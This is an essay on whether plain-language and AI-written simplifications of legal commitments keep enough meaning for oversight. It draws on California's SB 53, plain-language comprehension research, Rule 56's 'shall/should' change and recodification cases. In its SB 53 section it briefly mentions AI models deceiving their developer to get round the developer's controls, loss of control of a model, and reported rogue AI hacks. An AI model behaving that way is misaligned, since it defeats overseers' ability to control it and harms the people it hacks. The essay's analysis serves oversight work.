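# Can AI simplifications of technical commitments keep enough meaning for human oversight?

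## What is a technical commitment, and what must an overseer know about it?

A commitment is a statement that binds an actor to do something or not to do it, along with any conditions, limits and consequences. Technical commitments are common in statutes, contracts, standards and company policies, and much of their meaning depends on specialist or defined terms. An overseer is anyone who has to judge, approve, check or contest what another party has committed to or done, such as a regulator, a legislator, a caseworker or a citizen with a complaint. Many overseers never read the original document, or source text. They read a simplification, which is any easier version of the source text and is increasingly written by an AI model. A simplification can be easy to read and still mislead the reader about what someone has to do.

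### One clause and its parts

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and guard against them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), if "a large frontier developer makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework", it "shall clearly and conspicuously publish the modified frontier AI framework and a justification" within 30 days.

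Seventeen days after the governor signed the Act, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, explained it to general readers in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. They wrote, "If a company alters its framework, it must publish the updated framework", and added that the company must include a justification and publish within thirty days. The quoted sentence is clear, and a reader would be unlikely to suspect that anything was missing.

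| Part of the commitment | In the Act | In the sentence by Singer and Phillips-Robins |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "a large frontier developer" | "a company" |
| Obligation strength | "shall" | "must", the same force |
| Action | publish the modified framework and a justification, "clearly and conspicuously" | publish both, in any manner |
| Trigger | a modification to the framework | the same |
| Threshold | the modification is "material" | absent |
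| Deadline | 30 days | the same |
| Exception | redactions on listed grounds; some federal conflicts | absent |
| Defined terms | "large frontier developer", "frontier AI framework" | absent |
| Consequence | civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | absent |

The term "large frontier developer" depends on several other definitions. It means a developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year and has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. "Frontier AI framework" similarly depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers only certain single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The law does not define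 "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out, so it is open to argument whether a given change is material and therefore whether the duty applies at all.

The exceptions and the penalty are elsewhere in the Act. A developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A reader of the official clause alone would also miss all of this, so an overseer needs to know more than the sentence that states the duty.

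Singer and Phillips-Robins do give the revenue and computing thresholds earlier in their article and the penalty near the end, but they never apply the terms "material" or "clearly and conspicuously" to this duty.

### Paraphrase, summary and what goes missing

A paraphrase gives about the same content as its source in plainer words, and a summary leaves some of that content out. The Carnegie sentence paraphrases the clause. A summary of the clause would be "Large developers must publish their revised frameworks."

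A simplification is faithful if the source text supports everything in it. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) wrote that developers must post a material modification within 30 days "together with a brief justification". The word "brief" is not in the Act. This addition is small, but it would make a regulator more willing to accept two lines of explanation.

A simplification is complete if it contains everything in the source that matters for the reader's task. A text can be entirely faithful and still omit a great deal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) states that developers must update their frameworks once a year or upon a "material modification", but omits the 30-day deadline and the justification. The "AI Summary" on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50's *CA SB53* page covers frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and penalties,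 but omits the duty to publish revisions.

People make the same omission. The Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the front of the Act, lists the developer's obligations as writing, implementing and publishing a framework, but omits the duty to "comply with" it. The digest also refers at one point to assessments of risk from "internet use" where the Act has "internal use", which looks like a slip but changes the subject of the assessments.

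Keeping the parts makes a simplification harder to read. Mayer Brown (2025), also a law firm, preserved the actor, the threshold, the action, the justification and the deadline, and lost only "clearly and conspicuously". Its sentence has 31 words, compared with 37 in the Act and 22 in the Carnegie version, and someone who does not know what a large frontier developer is will find it scarcely easier than the Act's. Even a version that keeps "large" and "material" can change the action. In Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), developers publish the "material modifications" with a justification. The Act requires them to publish the whole modified framework, which is longer and possibly less helpful to a reader looking for the change.

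### What oversight asks of a reader

Someone looking for a breach needs to know the actor, the trigger, the threshold, the exact action, the deadline and the exceptions, but not yet the size of the penalty. The AI summary on BillTrack50 shows why the actor matters. According to the summary, large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. This is true, but the Act puts that duty on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A reader checking on a smaller developer that had not reported an incident would wrongly conclude that there was no breach. An official who wants to know whom the state can fine for a missing report would still get the right answer from the summary, because the Act's civil penalty falls only on large developers.

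Comparing two versions of a text depends on obligation strength and on every qualifier, at the same level of detail on both sides. In a study of how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters at least one of six things:

- scope
- threshold or trigger
- actor
- obligation strength
- disclosure scope
- consequence

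Obligations are strongest when worded with "must" or "will", weaker with "intend to" or "aim to", and weaker still with "may" or "could". Recommendations are the weakest. If a commitment weakened from "must" to a recommendation, and summaries of both versions read "the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities", an overseer reading them would not see the change. In a real case, an earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits of some AI systems, but legislators removed them before final passage, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note. The summary "requires large developers to publish safety frameworks" would fit the bill with or without the audits.

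A person who has to approve or refuse a text needs to know what it does not require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the Act into practice, reports that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for a stricter approach, in which the state would take over from companies the setting of baseline safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A legislator weighing that change should know that under the present clause a developer can loosen its own framework without any official's consent, and that the Act sets no standard for how good the justification must be. None of the paraphrases above mentions these points, because the clause contains no wording about them to paraphrase.

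Contesting a decision requires the most exact reading, because defined terms settle disputes. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack. The definition of "critical safety incident" helps explain why. An event qualifies if it involves death or bodily injury from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of a model, or if a catastrophic risk has actually caused harm. Otherwise, it qualifies only if a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody will often meet none of these conditions, but a reader who had only the phrase "critical safety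 incidents", as in the AI summary, would surely count it.

The Act also defines that term twice. The definition in the whistleblower chapter also includes theft of model weights that results in damage to property, which the definition in the chapter on developers' duties leaves out. A simplification that explains the term once will be wrong for one of the two chapters. Someone contesting a decision also needs to know which routes are available. A member of the public cannot sue for the civil penalty, but an employee who works on these risks can report a violation to the Attorney General and is protected from retaliation.

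### The same-decision test

Since the tasks differ this much, whether a simplification is accurate enough for oversight depends on the task. A workable standard is that a simplification is good enough for a task if someone who reads only the simplification would decide the relevant cases the same way as a careful reader of the source text.

A reader who uses the Carnegie paraphrase to look for breaches can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a large developer corrects a misspelt name in its framework and publishes no justification. The reader would conclude that the developer broke the law, but the Act covers only "material" changes, and whatever "material" turns out to mean, it cannot include a spelling correction. Suppose the same developer deletes a testing requirement some months later and, on the twentieth day, puts the new framework and an honest justification on a page of its website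 that no menu or link leads to. The reader would conclude that the developer complied, but it has almost certainly broken the Act, which requires it to publish "clearly and conspicuously". The first mistake wastes an investigator's time, but the second is worse because the reader misses a breach and has no reason to look again.

The paraphrase also gets much right. If a large developer drops a testing requirement and publishes nothing for two months, both readers find a breach, and this may well be the most common case.

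The Act does not settle every case. Suppose a developer changes one "will" to "intends to". Zhu would code that as a material change to a single commitment, but the Act refers to a material modification to the framework as a whole. A careful reader of the Act would be unsure whether it covers this change. A simplification passes here if its reader would be unsure about the same point. The Carnegie sentence fails because a reader who sees "alters" would confidently answer yes.

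The test's result depends on which cases someone chooses, since nearly any simplification will pass on easy ones. The test also relies on careful readers of the source agreeing, and lawyers often don't. Counting how many parts of the clause survive avoids both problems, but it is cruder because it gives the loss of the word "material" the same weight as the loss of a cross-reference.

### Why overseers read the short version anyway

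The Act is 6,879 words long by the count on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, and overseers must also read the frameworks it governs, which are separate documents. Zhu collected 43 versions of these frameworks from twelve developers, along with nine companion documents. In nine instances, a developer had replaced a file with changed text under the same label or web address. Few legislators or board members could keep up with that, and fewer have the background to say what 10^26 operations implies about a model. Writers of policy documents plan for such readers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues tell readers of *Trust but Verify* that they can get the core argument of each chapter from its introduction alone.

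A writer's expertise does not guarantee an accurate simplification. Singer was a lead writer of the California policy report whose principles the Act draws on, but Singer and Phillips-Robins write that developers notify the state's Office of Emergency Services "immediately" when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The Act allows 24 hours, and the notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

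Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to *Article 14*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, such a system must be provided to the organisation using it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations. It must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. An AI tool that condenses a file for a caseworker supplies such information, but the article applies only if the tool is classed as high-risk.

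Awareness of automation bias seems to give weak protection against omission. A reader may know that people trust summaries too much and still be unable to tell that a particular summary has dropped the word "material". The provision is also easy to simplify badly. The article is meant to equip overseers, but a plausible rendering such as "Human overseers must guard against automation bias" moves the duty onto them.

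## Do readers understand plain-language versions written by people better than the originals?

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how well readers understand legal texts that lawyers, officials and professional writers have put into plain language. On the whole, people who read the plain version understand and remember more than people who read the original. The gain is often moderate, and readers of the plain version still get a good deal wrong. The researchers also mostly assumed that the two versions meant the same thing, so we learn from their studies how well readers understand a simplification that keeps the original's meaning, but very little about how often simplifications keep it.

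### What happened when people got the plain version

In 1979, Robert and Veda Charrow published one of the earliest experiments, which tested jury instructions, in which a judge explains the law to jurors before they decide a case. Jurors heard the instructions aloud, and their comprehension was 45% with the standard wording and 59% with a plain version, according to Joseph Kimble's *Answering the Critics of Plain Language* (1994–95). Kimble, a prominent American advocate of plain legal writing, calls this an improvement of about 31%, which is relative to the score for the standard wording. The gain was 14 percentage points, and jurors who heard the plain version still missed about two-fifths.

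Unlike listeners, most overseers can reread a hard sentence. Robert Benson later reported that people who received some of the same instructions both aloud and in writing understood the plain versions almost completely.

The table adds other results that Kimble collected, along with recent figures for contracts from MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*.

| Text and audience | Measure | Original | Plain version |
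|---|---|---|---|
| Jury instructions, heard by jurors | comprehension | 45% | 59% |
| Two other sets of jury instructions | comprehension | 51% and 65% | 80% on both |
| Medical consent form | correct answers out of 5 | 2.36 | 4.52 |
| Contracts, read by non-lawyers | recall | about 38% | 45–50% |
| Contracts, read by lawyers | recall | about 45% | over 50% |

The tasks differed, so the rows can't be compared with each other. An average score also doesn't show which parts people remembered. Someone who remembers a duty but forgets its threshold may score well and still misjudge whether a company has broken that duty.

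Plain-language versions do not always help. In one study of four legal documents, plain-language techniques cut readers' errors by about half on three, but errors rose on the fourth, an insurance policy. After studying the policy further, the researchers revised it again, adding examples, and errors fell. The writers presumably thought their first plain version was clear and learned otherwise only by testing it on readers.

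### Which features of legal writing do the harm

The older experiments changed many things at once, so they could not show which changes mattered. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) set out to separate their effects. They first compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, in a collection of about 10 million words, to find which difficult features were unusually common in contracts. They then tested contract passages with and without those features in two experiments with 184 people in total.

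Centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt another clause in the middle, were the most harmful feature, followed by uncommon words. Readers understood and remembered more when "tenant" and "landlord" replaced "lessee" and "lessor", according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the department where Martínez and Gibson worked. Passive verbs and passages in capital letters were also much more common in contracts, but they did not make the passages harder to understand. Plain-language guides usually tell writers to avoid the passive, but in contracts this seems to matter less than avoiding centre-embedded clauses and uncommon words.

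The usual explanation for the harm from embedding is that it strains working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while doing something else. In "The tenant whom the landlord whose agent signed the lease sued left," the reader meets a tenant, a landlord and an agent before learning what the tenant or the landlord did, and has to remember both unfinished clauses until "sued" and "left" complete them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, George Miller and Noam Chomsky predicted in 1963, from a formal model of a reader with limited memory, that people would find such sentences hard to understand. A rare word adds a different kind of work, because the reader has to recall or guess its meaning partway through the sentence. A passive such as "the rent is paid by the tenant" keeps its parts close together, which may be why passives did no harm.

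An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *What did I sign?* (Martínez, Mollica and colleagues, 2021), suggests that plain wording also helps strong readers. People with more language experience understood contracts better, but the researchers found no sign that plain wording helped them more or less than it helped others.

### One sentence, rewritten in steps

The 2022 paper includes a sentence about severance pay in which a definition interrupts the rule. The sentence opens "In the event that any payment or benefit by the Company", followed by a 22-word bracket that defines "all such payments and benefits" as the "Total Payments" and adds that they include those under Section 3(a). The rest of the rule comes after the bracket: if a payment "would be subject to excise tax", the cash severance payments "shall be reduced". A rewrite has to keep the condition, the consequence, the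 definition and the inclusion of payments and benefits under Section 3(a).

1. **Move the bracket into sentences of its own.** The condition then runs straight on to the consequence. The word "such" needs care. Inside the bracket, "all such payments" means payments by the Company. After the complete sentence, the same words could mean only the payments that attract the tax, and the definition would shrink. The researchers avoided this by writing "by the Company" again in place of "such".
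2. **Replace the rare words.** "In the event that" becomes "if", "hereinafter referred to as" gives way to "means", and "hereof" becomes "of this contract".
3. **Keep the passive.** "Shall be reduced" can become "must be reduced", but an active verb would need a subject, and the sentence does not name who makes the reduction. "The Company must reduce" would be a guess.

The result reads: "If any payment or benefit from the Company would be subject to excise tax, the cash severance payments must be reduced. 'Total Payments' means all payments and benefits from the Company. This includes those under Section 3(a) of this contract." It keeps all four parts of the original and has 40 words instead of 47. The researchers' own version makes only the first change, which is the kind that helped readers most.

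A reader of the new version may still not know what excise tax is or how much the severance pay falls, but the original sentence does not explain either one.

### Difficult wording and difficult ideas

In *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, Masson and Waldron (1994) examined how difficult contracts remain to understand once their wording is easy. They first removed or replaced archaic and redundant terms in a set of standard contracts, then simplified the words and sentence structure, and finally defined the legal terms or replaced them with simpler ones. People without legal training read the contracts, paraphrased them and answered questions about them.

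Simpler words and sentences reliably improved comprehension, but it remained very low in absolute terms. Masson and Waldron's analysis of the wrong answers suggested that readers still had difficulty with the complex legal concepts themselves, some of which conflicted with what they already knew or believed.

A lease for two flatmates could easily produce this kind of error. The sentence "Each tenant is responsible for the whole rent" has no embedded clause and no rare word, but a reader who believes that flatmates owe half each may still take it to mean that the two must cover the whole rent between them. That reader will be surprised if the other flatmate moves out and the landlord demands the full amount. Adding an example, such as "If your flatmate stops paying, the landlord can ask you for all of it", would probably help more than simplifying the words further. The insurance policy that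 readers understood better after the writers added examples is some evidence for this, although the writers changed other things in that revision too.

The results of Martínez and colleagues are compatible with those of Masson and Waldron, although the title of the 2022 Martínez paper blames poor writing and so seems to contradict the earlier work. Martínez and colleagues showed that wording makes a large difference when the content stays the same, but that does not mean good wording is enough for readers to grasp the content. Non-lawyers in their experiments still failed to recall half or more of the plain versions. Some of that is surely ordinary forgetting, which recall scores cannot separate from failure to understand.

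The kind of help an overseer should ask for depends on whether the wording or the idea is hard. A paraphrase can make the wording easier, but a board member would still have to work out how much a safety framework has to change before the change is "material", because that idea is just as hard in short sentences.

### Lawyers as readers and judges of plain versions

Lawyers also do better with plain versions. In 2023 the MIT group gave the same kind of reading task to American lawyers (105 of them, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*). The lawyers did better than non-lawyers on both versions, but they too recalled more of the plain one. Non-lawyers with a plain contract did about as well as lawyers with a traditional one, at least in these tests of memory. Earlier work in Victoria, Australia, found that lawyers and law students understood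 plain versions of legislation in between a third and a half of the time they needed for the originals.

A separate group of more than 100 lawyers rated contract passages. They judged the plain passages higher in quality, thought clients were more likely to agree to them, and were more willing to hire whoever wrote them. They also rated the plain passages as equally enforceable, which advocates of plain language could cite against the worry that simplification weakens a contract.

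It is weak evidence for that purpose. In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting whose company sells contract templates, objected that the pair of passages he examined used exaggerated legalese. Among contracts filed with the American securities regulator over 60 days, 13 used "scienter" and 21 used "inter se", compared with 3,742 that used "negligence". Lawyers may therefore have disliked the traditional passage because it was unusually bad. Adams also argued that the enforceability rating could hardly have come out differently, because if the original is enforceable, a plain version with the same meaning is too.

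The design of the rating experiment adds to the problem because each lawyer saw only one version of a passage and could not compare the two. A plain version that had lost a condition could have received the same rating, since a contract with one condition fewer is usually still valid. An overseer needs to know whether the plain version has the same terms as the original.

### Is traditional wording precise because courts have tested it?

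The main objection to plain language is that it is less precise. One argument is that complicated rules need complicated sentences. Another is that once a court has ruled on a phrase, lawyers know what it means, and a new phrase that seems to mean the same thing may have to go through the courts again. This helps explain why contract lawyers reuse old templates, which they see as less risky.

Kimble replies that clarity and precision rarely conflict. Terms of art, which are technical terms with an established legal meaning, are sometimes necessary, and a plain version can keep them. But they made up less than 3% of the text examined in one 1985 study, so they don't justify traditional wording in the rest. Kimble also doubts that traditional wording is very precise, and argues that revising a text into plain language exposes ambiguities that the old style hid. On errors in plain versions,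 Kimble quotes the Law Reform Commission of Victoria, which blamed them on the difficulty of understanding the original and said that writers could restore missing details without returning to the old style.

Another weakness of the litigation argument is that few contracts seem to reach court. *Readable Contracts, part 2*, a University of Texas article, cites estimates that at most 9% of contracts lead to disputes and fewer than 0.1% end up in court. Court rulings also don't always settle what a phrase means. Adams lists "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless" among the stock phrases that keep causing disputes.

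*Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) provides evidence that complicated rules do not need complicated sentences. The researchers asked 80 members of the public to write about crimes and their punishments. Centre-embedded clauses appeared in 54.6% of the sentences people wrote as lawmakers, but in only 25.7% of those they wrote as tour guides describing such a law to foreign visitors. The content was supposed to be equally complex in both cases, so much of the embedding seems to come from a feeling for how laws ought to sound. The researchers conclude that laws can be simplified without losing content, but their scoring does not quite support this. They counted embedded clauses but not the conditions each writer kept, so some of the tour guides' sentences may have been simpler because they left something out.

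Legal language may also make a provision seem more authoritative. *The socio-pragmatic function of linguistic complexity in the domain of law* reports a later experiment in which people rated how authoritative legal provisions seemed. Provisions with more jargon got higher ratings, but only when the sentences were simple and didn't use the word "shall". A plain version without jargon or "shall" could therefore seem less binding than the original, even if it keeps every condition. However, ratings of authority are only a rough guide to how people would read an obligation.

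Kimble seems to be right about most of the words in most documents. The severance sentence, for example, did not need "hereinafter". The 3% figure is less reassuring for oversight, because the meaning of a commitment can depend on very few words. In SB 53's publication duty, "material" is one word out of 37, or 2.7%. Kimble would presumably keep it, but a writer who does not recognise which words have legal effect might remove it, and none of these experiments tested how often writers make that mistake.

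The researchers could not easily have included the disputed stock phrases. Adams points out that if they had, their plain versions would arguably have had different meanings from the originals, and the experiments would no longer have tested clarity alone. A fair comparison of wording has to assume that the plain version means the same as the original, which critics of plain language deny. The experiments show that readers cope better with plain wording, but they can't settle whether the meaning survives. That would require the same-decision test, with lawyers as the readers and borderline cases as the questions. Courts have sometimes had to do something similar when a rewritten law was in dispute.

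Not all of Kimble's examples of successful redrafting kept the original rules. Subject experts checked and rechecked a version of Victoria's complex Takeovers Code that was almost half as long, which is good evidence that a large cut need not change the rules. But a task force on Australian company law cut one section from 15,000 words to 2,000 and, in doing so, removed many requirements that it considered unnecessary. The result may be excellent law reform, and the team held 23 testing sessions with likely users, but the short text would badly mislead anyone who used it as a guide to the old section.

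### What the international standard asks for

Decades of official encouragement have not made statutes much easier to read. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity*, Martínez (2024) compared every law the US Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 with four other kinds of text and found that the laws remained unusually complex throughout. Plain versions will be needed for a long time, and an international standard for them, ISO 24495-1, has existed since 2023. According to Üveges (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Transformer-Based Models for Plain Language Classification*, the International Plain Language Federation, which brings together the field's main professional associations, coordinated the standard's development.

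The Federation defines plain language by its effect on readers, with wording, structure and design clear enough for the intended audience to find what they need, understand it and use it. *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* describes how a working group of specialists developed this definition. They could have chosen a readability formula, which scores a text on features such as sentence length, or a list of recommended and forbidden wordings. Either would have been easier to apply, but a text can satisfy both and still confuse the people who have to use it.

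ISO 24495-1 follows the same approach and sets out general principles for any language and subject. Moreno, Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *HULAT-UC3M @ CLEARS2025 Subtask 1*, summarise it as saying that the target audience should be able to find, understand, use and evaluate a text easily. A writer who wants to know whether the intended readers can use a text therefore has to let some of them try. Robyn Penman, an Australian critic of the plain-language movement, had already insisted in 1993 that only tests on readers could show whether they understood a document. A Spanish standard for easy reading, a stricter form of simplification mainly for people with intellectual disabilities, requires people from that group to validate the text.

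The four qualities in that summary don't include agreement with a source text. This is reasonable for a standard that also covers documents written in plain language from the start, which have no source text. The Law Reform Commission of Victoria considered writing this way the ideal, since it avoids translation altogether. But a simplification such as the Carnegie sentence on SB 53 could do well on all four qualities and still be wrong about the commitment.

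Plain-language versions written by human experts do depart from the originals in this way. Moreno and colleagues examined 2,400 official communications from Spanish municipalities and experts' plain-language adaptations of them. The originals averaged 431 words and the adaptations 189. Some adaptations added information, and others simplified too much and left out relevant content. The researchers give examples but no overall error rate, and much of the material was local news, where an omission matters less than in a contract. They also found no clear evidence that the experts had followed ISO 24495-1.

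Plain-language documents can be nearly as long as traditional ones. The State Bar of Michigan published a comparison of two leases for similar business premises, in which the traditional lease had 11,700 words and the plain one had 11,000. A writer who keeps nearly everything has fewer chances to drop a condition, but the tenant still has to read 11,000 words.

Tests with readers could also check whether a plain version agrees with its source, if the questions came from the source text. For example, a tester could ask readers of a plain version of SB 53 about the case of the misspelt name. If they thought the company had to publish a justification, the tester would know that the plain version had left out the word "material", even if they found the text clear.

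## What do courts do when a simplified text and its original disagree?

When a simplified text and its original disagree, courts respond differently depending on the role of the simplified text. If lawmakers have repealed the original and replaced it with a plain version, a court may enforce the plain version even though nobody meant to change the rule. If both texts exist side by side, the original usually governs, but an organisation that issued a misleading simplification may have to compensate readers for losses they suffered by relying on it. When the law requires officials to convey certain information but lets them choose the wording, judges have to decide whether a paraphrase conveyed enough.

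### "Shall", "should" and "shall" again

Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal judge can decide a case without a trial if the parties have no genuine disagreement about any fact that matters and the law favours one of them. Lawyers call this summary judgment. The rule's main verb has changed twice.

| Period | Wording when the conditions hold |
|---|---|
| 1938 to November 2007 | judgment "shall be rendered" |
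| December 2007 to November 2010 | judgment "should be rendered" |
| Since December 2010 | "the court shall grant summary judgment" |

The change to "should" came from a project to rewrite all the civil rules in plainer and more consistent language. Joseph Kimble, who argues that clarity and precision rarely conflict, was one of the project's drafting consultants. The rules' advisory committee assured lawyers that the new wording did not change the law. In its note on the neighbouring Rule 55, reprinted in Justia's *Rule 56*, the committee described the changes as "intended to be stylistic only". The project also avoided "shall" by convention, which drafters use in several senses, so it had to choose between "must" and "should".

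Neither "must" nor "should" fitted Rule 56 well, because the Supreme Court had never quite settled how much discretion the rule gave a judge. Two decisions it issued on the same day in 1986 differed on this point. In *Celotex v. Catrett*, the Court wrote that the rule "mandates" summary judgment against a party who cannot produce evidence for an essential part of the case. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby*, it allowed a judge to refuse summary judgment if a full trial seemed the better course. "Shall" was compatible with both decisions. "Must" would have removed the discretion *Anderson* allowed, so the committee chose "should" and cited earlier cases in which courts had recognised some discretion.

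The choice between "shall" and "should" could matter a good deal to the parties. Suppose a former employee sues a company and, after both sides exchange documents, has no evidence for an essential part of the claim. Under "shall", the company's lawyers could argue that the judge had to end the case. Under "should", the judge would seem free to send it to trial anyway, and the company might pay to settle a case it ought to win.

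In 2008, the committee proposed further amendments and kept "should". *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 56* (2009), a letter from a lawyer in Jacksonville, Florida, supported most of the proposals but named the continued use of "should" as its most significant concern. The law professor Edward Brunet, who also testified in 2009, thought "should" clearly added discretion to a standard that already had more than it needed.

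The committee then put "shall" back. In its 2010 note, reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 56*, it wrote that the word had "acquired significance over many decades of use", that neither "must" nor "should" suited the case law, and that removing "shall" had created an unacceptable risk of changing the standard. The U.S. Supreme Court (2010) adopted the amendment on 28 April 2010, and it took effect that December. *Must, Should, Shall* (Gensler, 2010) argues that this returned trial judges to whatever discretion they had on 30 November 2007, "no more, no less".

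Restoring "shall" therefore also restored the old uncertainty. This is the right result under the same-decision test, because a careful reader of the original rule would have been unsure whether a judge could refuse summary judgment to a party who qualified for it, while a reader of the 2007 version would probably have concluded that the judge could. Plain-language writers usually treat ambiguity as a fault in the original, often rightly, but the courts had spent decades working around the ambiguity in Rule 56, and a drafter could not choose a clearer word without taking a side.

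The episode is good evidence that expert drafters, working slowly and in public, can change the strength of an obligation while believing they are only improving the style. It is much weaker evidence that three years of "should" harmed anyone, because the committee acted on a risk and did not point to any lawsuit whose outcome the word had changed.

Under the current rule, as given in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the court "shall grant" summary judgment if the conditions are met and "should state on the record the reasons" for its decision. A summary such as "judges grant summary judgment and give their reasons" would make the two instructions look equally binding.

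### A tidied tax code that changed the law

The committee could correct Rule 56 before a court had to rule on the difference. In Texas, courts did have to rule on such a difference. The state's constitution directs the legislature to revise the statutes periodically. The legislature does this partly by recodification, in which it repeals old Acts and re-enacts their content in a better-organised code. It says it intends to leave the law unchanged.

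Texas recodified its Tax Code in 1981, including the rules on sales-tax refunds. A seller normally collects the tax from the customer and passes it on to the state. Under the earlier statute, only someone who had paid the tax directly to the state could claim a refund from the state, so a customer who had paid too much had to go through the seller. The new code let "the person who paid the tax" claim a refund and omitted the restriction. Fleming Foods, which had paid tax to its suppliers, claimed a refund from the state. The Comptroller, the state's chief tax official, answered that the new code was not meant to change anything and that the old restriction still applied.

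In *Fleming Foods v. Rylander* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court decided for the company. According to a Texas Legislature bill report, the court held that if a code provision is specific, direct and unambiguous, and a court cannot reconcile it with the earlier statute, the court must apply the code. A general declaration that the code changes nothing cannot revive a repealed statute or override clear new words. A judge may presumably still consult the old text when the new wording is ambiguous.

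The court's reasoning has a long history in Texas. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group, quotes a 1922 decision about the session laws, the volumes that contain each Act as the legislature passed it. That court wrote that they were "for all practical purposes inaccessible to the average citizen" and refused to suppose that people had to search them to learn their rights. People should be able to rely on the official text if it is clear.

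Many legislators were unhappy with this. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, a bill it passed in 2001 included a finding that *Fleming Foods* was inconsistent with the legislature's "clear and repeatedly expressed intent". This does not seem to have changed the court's approach. The legislature's 2009 *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 4126* records that state agencies and other courts had followed the decision ever since. According to a companion report from the legislature, supporters of C.S.H.B. 4126 complained that the court still did not regard statements of legislative intent as controlling. They wanted to amend the court's jurisdiction and the state's general law on interpreting codes.

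Both sides had a reasonable case. The legislators had said plainly that they were not changing the law, and it is odd for a court to find that they changed it by accident. But the state wrote the code, and a taxpayer reading it could not have seen that a restriction was missing. Under the *Fleming Foods* rule, the state bears the consequences when a drafting mistake gives people a new right. The same rule would hurt citizens if the drafters had dropped a right by mistake, because a court would reject a citizen's argument from the old statute, as it rejected the Comptroller's.

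### Telling courts to ignore changes of style

By contrast, Australia's federal Acts Interpretation Act has a section headed "Changes to style not to affect meaning" (section 15AC). When a later Act appears to express an earlier Act's idea in different words for the sake of a clearer style, courts must not treat the ideas as different merely because the wording changed (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024).

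If section 15AC had applied in the United States, it would have suited Rule 56 well. A judge could have read "should" as a clearer way of writing "shall", and the committee's notice about style would have supported that reading. Applying the section to *Fleming Foods* would have been harder because the Texas code omitted the restriction on refunds entirely. A judge would first have to find that the shorter provision expressed the same idea as the longer one, and the omission is the best evidence that it did not. An instruction about style seems to protect a rewritten text better against a badly chosen synonym than against a lost condition.

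Any rule that protects the old meaning also makes the plain text a little less reliable for its intended readers. Someone with only the plain Act cannot be sure what it means without knowing whether an earlier Act expressed the same idea, and how. Lawyers can find that out, but the people for whom the drafters simplified the Act mostly can't. The Texas court in 1922 thought no citizen should have to search through old volumes in this way. However, drafters may find it easier to attempt plain rewriting if they know that a slip in style will not change the law.

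### Counting the accidents in New Zealand

New Zealand rewrote its income tax law in plain English in four stages, ending with the Income Tax Act 2007. The Rewrite Advisory Panel's *Panel Statement RAP 002* describes the aim as legislation that is clear, plainly expressed and easy to understand. The government set up the Panel in 1995 to help with the rewrite. Its members came from the accountants' institute, the Law Society and the tax department, Inland Revenue, with an independent chair. In 2004 the government also asked it to deal with unintended changes in the law, and anyone who thought the rewrite had altered a rule by accident could ask the Panel to investigate.

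According to Scoop's *Job done for Rewrite Advisory Panel*, the Panel had dealt with 176 public submissions about unintended changes by the time it finished its work in June 2014, and it recommended that parliament correct the law in about 80% of them, or roughly 140. Specialists had drafted the text over more than a decade, overseen by other specialists. About 500 further amendments dealt with minor items such as ambiguities.

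These figures can't give an error rate, because the Acts are very long and nobody counted how many rules the drafters rewrote without trouble. Some submissions may also have overlapped. There could have been more than 140 accidental changes, since the Panel would not have heard about a change that nobody noticed or that everyone who noticed was happy with. The 80% figure shows that tax practitioners were usually right when they compared the new law with the old and thought a rule had changed.

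Inland Revenue's *Summary of unintended legislative change submissions* also lists cases under the 2004 Act in which the Panel found no accidental change, either because the new provision had the same outcome as its counterpart in the 1994 Act or because the change was deliberate. Parliament had listed its deliberate changes in a schedule to the Act, so a reader who finds a difference between the two texts can check the schedule. A difference that is not listed there is probably a mistake.

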